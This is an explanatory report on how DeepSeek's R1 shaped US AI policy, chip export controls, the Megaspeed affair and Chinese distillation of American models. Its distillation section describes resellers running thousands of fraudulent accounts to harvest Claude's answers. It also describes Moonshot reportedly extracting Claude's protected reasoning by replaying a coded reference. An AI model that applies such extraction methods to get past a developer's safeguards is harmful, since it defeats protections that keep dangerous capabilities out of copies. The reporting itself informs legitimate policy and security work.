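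OpenAI and Anthropic both used R1 to support their existing plans. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it an impressive model, promised better ones, and said computing power now mattered more than ever. He admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In March OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and it described DeepSeek as state-controlled. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older, and argued that this made chip controls more important. His co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed", meaning that powerful AI would spread whatever the leading companies did.

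### Five policies from one model

Within three weeks, people had cited R1 to argue for looser rules, tighter chip controls, more data centres, antitrust action and open models. Each argument needed a further premise beyond R1 itself, and some of those premises were much better than others.

David Sacks argued for looser rules on the day of the market fall, writing that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order. *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used R1 to argue for national rules in place of a patchwork of state laws.

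The claim that rules had already let China catch up is weak. The main federal duty on frontier developers was to report their training runs and safety tests, and most of the 600 or more AI bills that R Street cited were still proposals in state legislatures. DeepSeek also worked under regulation, since China requires companies to register public chatbots with the government. The claim that future rules could help China catch up is stronger, because a short American lead leaves less room for any delay they cause.

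Supporters of tighter chip controls had to show that DeepSeek would have done better with more chips. Liang had said as much in 2024, when he told an interviewer that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the council's collection *DeepSeek* (Froman 2025), divided the debate into two camps. "Downplayers" suspected a hidden supply of advanced chips, while "hypers" thought DeepSeek had shown it could do without them. Doshi thought it too early to weaken the controls, since DeepSeek had almost certainly used loopholes that Washington could close. Nvidia later confirmed that it had delivered the H800 chips for R1 before restrictions on them took effect, so R1 was poor evidence of what a stricter ban could achieve.

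The case for more data centres looked odd at first, since R1 had just made computing power seem less important. Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in data centres, the day after R1's release. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued in *DeepSeek Is a Reality Check Washington Can't Afford to Get Wrong* that R1 had undercut Stargate's logic.

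Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied to this kind of worry with the *Jevons paradox*, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. If each task needs a tenth of the computing power but people run twenty times as many tasks, the total doubles. The argument for more data centres therefore depended on demand growing faster than the computing power needed per task fell. Nadella had an interest in this argument because Microsoft had data centres to fill, but investors came to agree with him. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the crash.

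Two think tanks drew opposite conclusions about antitrust. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) argued that small companies make the breakthroughs, so regulators should stop large ones from buying or crushing them. DeepSeek came from a hedge fund, not from Baidu or the other giants Beijing had favoured. Omaar replied, in effect, that Chinese start-ups could partner with large companies more freely, so Washington should ease its antitrust rules.

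Brookings had the better evidence about how R1 was developed, because DeepSeek succeeded without such a partnership. Omaar's main example was a rumour that DeepSeek was talking to ByteDance. But her point about what would happen next was reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic also began as start-ups and needed billions of dollars from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to keep growing.

The argument for *open models* assumes that developers will build on the best free model they can get, and that the country that made it benefits. The first assumption is well supported. By September people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and it was the most popular reasoning model of its kind there. The second is harder to show. Cornyn expected American companies to profit from R1, which suggests that the benefits need not go to the country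 that made the model. R Street worried more about influence than profit, and argued that if Washington restricted American open models, Chinese ones would replace them.

### What Trump had already decided

The order of events rules out R1 as the cause of the Trump administration's first decisions on AI.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
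| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate |
| 23 January | Trump signs a replacement order on AI |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses $589 billion in market value |
| 11 February | Vice President JD Vance speaks in Paris |
| 16 April | The House Select Committee publishes its report on DeepSeek |
| 8 May | Altman testifies to the Senate again |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |

The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump revoked it, along with many others, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The stated reasons were diversity programmes, open borders, climate policy and the burden of regulation, not China or AI.

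Three days after the repeal, Trump issued a replacement order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" (quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). The order also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, so that deadline was in place four days before the market fell. Sacks cited R1 in favour of the repeal a week after Trump had ordered it.

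Congress did not act quickly either. Days after the crash, the law firm Mintz wrote in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda* that members were vocal about AI but showed no sign of speeding up legislation. The firm thought R1 might even push Trump away from deregulation, because hawks in his party now had a stronger argument for export controls.

### Vance in Paris

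Vance ended most of that uncertainty at an international AI summit in Paris in February. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He said hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and governments should be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe.

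Vance's speech mostly attacked European regulation, and his position followed from the orders that Trump had signed in January. R1 does not explain the speech, though it may have made European leaders listen more closely. Vance did warn other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian governments, but his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G networks, which were older American complaints about China.

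### Altman changes his message

In 2023 Altman suggested that the government license powerful models. On 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing such models. He also said that the American lead over China was not very large.

R1 may explain this reversal. Requiring a licence from an American agency would not stop a model like R1, and it could delay OpenAI while DeepSeek caught up. OpenAI had used R1 to make this kind of argument two months earlier, when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws.

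But Altman had begun to change course before R1. In July 2024 he wrote in *The Washington Post* that the world faced a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. The next month OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill on safety tests, partly because it would slow innovation. By 2025 OpenAI was a partner in Stargate, and the White House was hostile to safety rules. R1 gave Altman better evidence for the race argument, but OpenAI had enough commercial and political reasons to make it anyway.

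### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House on 23 July, is the best single record of the lessons from R1 that the administration accepted. It called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres, and a review of Biden-era antitrust investigations that might burden AI companies. The antitrust review was closer to Omaar's view than to Brookings'. The plan also proposed stricter enforcement of chip export controls, although the administration had just agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip to China.

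The plan's passage on open models shows R1's influence most clearly. The plan called for "leading open models founded on American values" and said such models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards. It left developers free to keep their models closed, and promised companies and universities better access to computing power.

Support for open models predated R1. Vance had long favoured them, and in 2024 Biden's Commerce Department had recommended against restricting them. That year, supporters mostly talked about competition and research within the United States. After R1, they could point to a Chinese model that millions of people had downloaded. R1 gave them an argument that China hawks could accept, though it probably didn't persuade many opponents of openness.

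Federal safety testing continued in a narrower form. Biden had created an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and its future was uncertain after the repeal of his AI order. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. The Action Plan then gave it the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The plan funded research on controlling AI, but its main list of risks to test for left out models that evade human control, which Biden's order had included. Developers no longer had a legal duty to report their test results, so CAISI depended on their cooperation.

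The plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for security flaws and signs of Communist Party censorship. An American testing body would have had little reason to do this when Chinese models were years behind and few Americans used them. In September 2025 CAISI published its first such evaluation, which compared the original R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek's newer V3.1 with American models.

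## Why do safety advocates and China hawks agree on chip export controls?

China hawks support chip export controls because they want a weaker rival, while safety advocates think a longer American lead would leave more time for caution. Both groups rely on the claim that Chinese developers would fall further behind if they had fewer American chips. In 2025 this alliance lost to Nvidia and the White House, which agreed to sell China more powerful chips. By early December 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia, the alliance was close to winning.

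### How a chip shortage slows a developer

A developer with few chips has to wait longer for a large model or train a smaller one. DeepSeek trained V3 in about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. A model that needed ten times as much computation would have taken a year and a half on the same chips, and would probably have been out of date by the time it was finished.

Developers also need chips to test which methods work and to run finished models for customers. A company short of chips may have to choose between training its next model and serving the customers whose payments would fund it.

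At best, export controls delay Chinese developers and raise their costs. They don't undo training that has already happened or stop distillation, and chips bought before a ban keep working for years. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

### A weaker rival or a longer lead

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes the hawks' case in military terms. In a committee statement, he said advanced chips were already shaping the fighting in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and decisions about nuclear weapons. He told a hearing in January 2026 that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

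In April, Mast and House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford (2026) said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened America's advantage. Outsiders cannot check what the briefing contained.

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, written in the week after Kimi K3 alarmed Washington, supports the controls from a safety perspective. It argues that advanced models increasingly resemble weapons, that Chinese companies take fewer safety precautions, and that their habit of publishing weights could give anyone access to dangerous abilities. It also warns that if AI systems start improving AI themselves, whoever has the most compute at that point might gain a permanent lead. By its estimate, OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total.

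Safety advocates and China hawks can support the same export bill without agreeing on how to use a longer American lead. A hawk can be satisfied if American companies use the extra months to go faster, whereas a safety advocate would think those months wasted unless someone used them to proceed more cautiously.

The same is true of people who disagree about regulation. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, she said that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had met no American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, calling the issue a rare case of bipartisanship. His own reason was that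 the United States had to win the AI race.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay within the limits the Biden administration had set in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese authorities then urged local companies to avoid the chip.

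The next concession was much larger. It covered Nvidia's H200, which on paper does more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump announced that the United States would receive 25%, as ArcaMax reported. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. A January 2026 rule required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and required the chips to be tested independently in the United States.

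Congress had been trying to tighten limits on chip sales to China. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the measure from the 2025 defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

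Soon after the H200 decision, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The first version would have required the government to notify Congress before any AI chip at least as capable as the H20 could be sold to adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the president's dealings with China and alleging that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it.

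Two weeks before Mast's committee voted on the bill, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that Republicans were mostly defending Trump's decision in public but worrying about it in private. Few defended it in committee. On 21 January, the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present (Roll Call, 2026).

### The case for selling

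Nvidia's best argument against the controls concerns software. Most AI developers use CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia built for its own chips. Moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting code, so Chinese developers have a reason to stay with Nvidia as long as they can buy from it. If Washington cuts them off, they have to switch, and their money and technical feedback go to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips.

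Huawei could then use a protected home market to develop better chips and sell them abroad. The United States would lose sales, and it would also lose leverage, because a threat to cut off supply works only on a customer who still depends on it. Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Sacks also warned against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

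The United States could follow this argument and still withhold its best chips from China. It could sell chips that are a generation old, taking business from Huawei while keeping its own developers ahead. That was the reasoning for allowing sales of the H200 and banning sales of Blackwell.

Nvidia would profit from this policy. Even with the restrictions, its weaker chips brought in $2.4 billion from China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Eastland. Controls on chipmaking machines would cost foreign companies money too. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important of these machines, expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

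### Licences for 880,000 chips

On 19 November 2026, Mast used his powers as chairman to publish the normally confidential export licensing records for Nvidia and its competitor AMD. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about a quarter.

The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

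None of these chips had shipped as of 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues, so Warren claimed more than the records show when she told the Senate that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China". Nvidia may have shipped some later. It said in November that it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, but it did not say how many it had shipped.

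The H200 decision is therefore poor evidence for either side, because chips that stayed in the United States could neither help the Chinese military nor keep Chinese programmers loyal to Nvidia. The approvals do show that the Commerce Department was willing to let China buy a lot of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May that his company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips from the H200's generation. Tencent alone was allowed to buy more than seven times that many.

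### Megaspeed and the rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them over the internet from data centres in Southeast Asia that had bought them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that this route supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute.

It was unclear whether renting was legal. A 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the rule did not specify whether this included customers who only rented computing time.

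Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, turned this into a political problem. It already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Huang told House investigators he did not believe it. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members.

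The government's handling of Megaspeed matters most for export policy. Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, according to the *Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarize. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

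By then the US government had also restricted remote access to rented chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

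The rule took effect on 19 November and has three main parts:

- Companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies.
- They need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned customers.
- Chinese companies that design advanced chips can no longer have them made abroad, by companies such as Samsung and TSMC, without an American licence.

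The limit for data centres is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The limit equals roughly 760 H800 chips, a little over a third of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. A small Chinese customer can still rent chips, but a developer can't rent enough in one place to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

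Chinese companies reacted quickly. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease on Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that the rule would set back companies across China and could slow their next models. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments while they waited for licences.

The rule covers foreign data centres, but it may still be possible to get around it. ChinaTalk raised the possibility that Chinese companies would rent computing power in Northern Virginia instead. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. Commerce had previously told companies that supplying computing capacity was outside its rules, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such services. Commerce now claims that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

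### The bills in the annual defence act

Lawmakers used the scandal to revive several export bills and tried to attach them to the defence act because Congress passes it every year.

| Bill | What it would do | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and restrict remote use of them | Approved 42–2, one present, 21 January 2026 |
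| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Approved |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170, S. 4281) | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, including by foreign companies | Approved 22 April 2026 |

Mast sponsors AI OVERWATCH in the House and Banks champions it in the Senate. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act.

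On 3 December, Scott agreed to include all three bills, shortly before he questioned Huang in public. Eastland reports that his was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had supported adding chip restrictions. In November lawmakers had also circulated text from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), but it was not one of the three. Congress had not passed the defence act by 4 December, and the White House could still ask for changes.

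Eastland says that AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would mainly stop him or a later president from allowing those sales. In Eastland's account, the ban starts one generation above the H200, which makes it much narrower than Mast's original bill.

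An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected to the Chip Security Act, saying that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. Three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install software that can report where its processors are. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though smugglers may still be able to defeat the software.

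With the MATCH Act, the hawks want to stop Huawei's manufacturers from getting the machines they need to make chips. This is their answer to the argument that chip controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei. Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without foreign tools China "can't make their own chips". The final text gives American officials time to negotiate with allies before imposing the limits on foreign companies. It also requires those companies to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned servicing.

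### What Liang told his investors

The best evidence that a chip shortage slows Chinese developers comes from a leaked transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and investors. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang put China six to 18 months behind the US and blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent.

Liang said DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a model with about 800 billion active parameters, nearly eight times as many as Kimi K3. Huawei had offered 16,000, or 8% of the number needed. Transformer puts Huawei's expected production for the year at 750,000, which would supply fewer than four such projects even if no chips went to anything else. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

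DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. Liang also did not say what kind of work he meant when he equated four Huawei chips with one from Nvidia. And a founder talking to investors has a reason to blame a problem that money could help solve. But his account fits how Moonshot and Tencent reacted to the November rule, and those companies had no reason to coordinate with him.

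How much the controls have lengthened the lag is harder to measure. Chinese developers were only about four to eight months behind in 2026, after more than three years of controls. Opponents can fairly call this a poor result, but the controls were never tight. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Chinese developers also rented chips, so the measured lag mostly shows how they do with partial access to American hardware. Chinese models released in 2027 will be a better test, if the November rule holds.

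### Did Moonshot use restricted chips for Kimi K3?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, made the most specific accusation of evading export controls in July 2026. He wrote on social media that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, which the United States does not allow Chinese companies to buy. He also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

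The word "likely" matters because having the chips does not prove that Moonshot trained K3 on them. The lease that Moonshot cancelled in November shows that it wanted overseas Blackwell chips, but those were for use from 2027. Transformer considers it almost certain that K3 was trained on Blackwell chips, but relies on Kratsios's account of how Moonshot got them. Kratsios's two charges also differ legally, because a Chinese company could not lawfully buy such servers, but whether it could lawfully rent the chips in Thailand was still disputed that July.

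Huang replied that the United States should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). His reply addresses the proposed punishment but not the charge. Nvidia also benefits when free models spread, because the people who download them need chips.

By December, Huang was more forthcoming about smuggling in general. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Mast was not convinced. After hearing from Nvidia's general counsel, he said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to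 Senate committee*).

If Kratsios is right, Moonshot still needed American chips to build the strongest Chinese model, which supports the hawks' view that those chips are worth withholding. It would also mean that export controls didn't stop the company from getting them.

### Does selling keep China dependent?

Liang's remarks also support half of Nvidia's argument, that export controls are speeding up Huawei, and that half is probably right. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that he told the investors the controls had given Chinese chipmakers an opening. He made training on domestic chips a priority and expected Huawei to begin delivering chips designed for training as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

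The other half, that sales would keep China dependent, looks weaker. Liang said that AI and other new technology were quickly eroding the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia, and that Huawei's only remaining problem was making enough chips. If he is right, developers could leave Nvidia whenever Huawei had enough to sell them, even if they had bought many H200s in the meantime. Beijing also discouraged H20 purchases in 2025, which suggests that it does not want to depend on Nvidia. But Liang said that he would not need to design his own chips if he could buy them at a reasonable price, so American sales would still take some business from Chinese chipmakers.

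Huawei can progress faster while DeepSeek progresses more slowly, because new chip factories take years to build and DeepSeek needs chips now. Which matters more depends on when someone expects AI to become decisive. A safety advocate who expects this to happen within a few years can accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s in exchange for a longer lead today. A China hawk who expects the rivalry to last for decades has more reason to worry about Huawei, so they need the MATCH Act to work.

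## How much of the Chinese progress is copied from American models?

Chinese developers have trained their models on a large scale on answers from American models, often obtained through false accounts. Nobody has shown publicly how much of their progress this explains. Training on these answers probably helps with the last stage of training and does much less for the long, expensive stage before it. There is good evidence that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Claude models, but only weak support for the White House's more specific charge that it copied Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

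### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing software. It sends a stronger model a short program that should find the median of a list of numbers but returns 6 for the list 2, 4, 6, 8. The stronger model explains that a list of even length has two middle numbers, so the program should average 4 and 6 and return 5. It then writes a corrected version. The developer checks that the new program works, saves the question and answer, and repeats this with many thousands of other questions.

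Next, the developer trains its own model to reproduce the saved answers. A language model writes one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *x* is the question, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*T*</sub> are the tokens of the saved answer, and *p* is the probability that the weaker model gives to each one. A token to which it gives 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, and one to which it gives 90% adds only 0.1. With enough varied examples, the model starts to answer new questions in the same way.

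Training a model on another model's outputs can work very well with a modest amount of data. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described training a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, the model solved 47%.

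DeepSeek was distilling its own model, and nobody objected. American developers also distil their large models into cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about developers that secretly collect answers from another company's model against that company's terms.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers have to go through resellers, who open accounts under false identities, sometimes with stolen credit cards or passwords, and pass their customers' requests to Claude. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic closes an account, the reseller switches to another.

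### What a copy contains

A model trained on a stronger model's answers picks up some of its skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools. The answers are most useful if they include the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and keeps the full version encrypted. A developer can also use a strong model to grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that DeepSeek could reward its own model for good ones.

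Distillation does not transfer the stronger model's weights or design. It also adds little to *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mostly affects *post-training*, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, whereas pretraining depends on computing power.

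Safety advocates worry most that copied models lose the original's safeguards. Claude refuses some requests about weapons and hacking, and Anthropic says those safeguards do not survive distillation. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a weaker model trained on a frontier model's reasoning could get better at dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either. If that is right, refusing dangerous questions protects a developer's own service but does not fully prevent the misuse of copies.

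### From OpenAI's suspicions to Anthropic's counts

OpenAI began privately raising the issue of distillation soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In 2025, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" by DeepSeek to distill its models, using new methods of concealment (quoted in Defense One, 2026). That wording refers to attempts, so it does not establish how much DeepSeek gained.

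On 23 February, Anthropic published more detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said request metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Anthropic, MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and the company moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

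In June, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, accusing Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised Alibaba's total and named seven developers.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February statement | Exchanges in the September report | What Anthropic says it did |
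|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May to July) | made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | sent its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | did the same with selected customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | extracted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 |
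| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | replayed its users' conversations through Claude |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | set up a reseller through a shell company |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | bought saved conversations from resellers |

Some customers of the Chinese company Moonshot thought they were using its model, Kimi, but were reading answers written by Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in one ten-day period. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a person in Chengdu, which were therefore sent to Anthropic, an American company.

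Moonshot also got around the protection on Claude's reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning so that it can continue a conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved this reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

These details make it hard to dismiss the accusations as a misreading of ordinary traffic. But they come from the private records of one company, which competes with the developers it accuses. The counts also cover different periods and uses. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, which is valuable help but not distillation.

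### The White House takes up the charge

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. His memorandum to government departments named no companies and imposed no penalties. In it he promised that the government would share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defences and "explore" ways to hold the culprits accountable. A day later the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

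Asia Times quotes Kratsios conceding that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". This matters for the race argument because a developer that relies on imperfect copies should find it hard to overtake the company it copies.

Kratsios was much more specific in July. Six days after K3's release, he wrote in his post about Moonshot's restricted chips that the company had also distilled Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to build K3.

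### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

Critics of the charge point out that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. That is very little time to collect Fable 5's answers, train a model as large as K3 on them and test the result.

But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, then suspended it on 12 June to comply with Commerce Department export controls, according to a notice written for Claude that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot could therefore have started collecting data 37 days before it released K3.

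Moonshot could have collected a useful number of Fable 5's answers in the three days in June before the suspension. Its 23 million exchanges between May and July average about 250,000 a day. At that rate, it could have saved 750,000 answers, nearly as many examples as DeepSeek used in the R1 experiment, and then had almost five weeks to train on them. The answers could not have shaped K3's pretraining, but they could have improved the model late in post-training. Given these dates, it is implausible that Fable 5 played a large role in K3's development, though it may have played a small one.

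Anthropic's September report is stronger evidence against Kratsios's claim. It describes the campaigns Anthropic had found since February as aimed at its Opus models, and says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded in the ten-day period went to Opus. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and the only developer it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because the model's safeguards hindered it. Anthropic had every reason to publicise any theft from Fable, its best model. Kratsios may have seen evidence that neither he nor Anthropic published, but the public evidence suggests that Moonshot probably learned from Opus.

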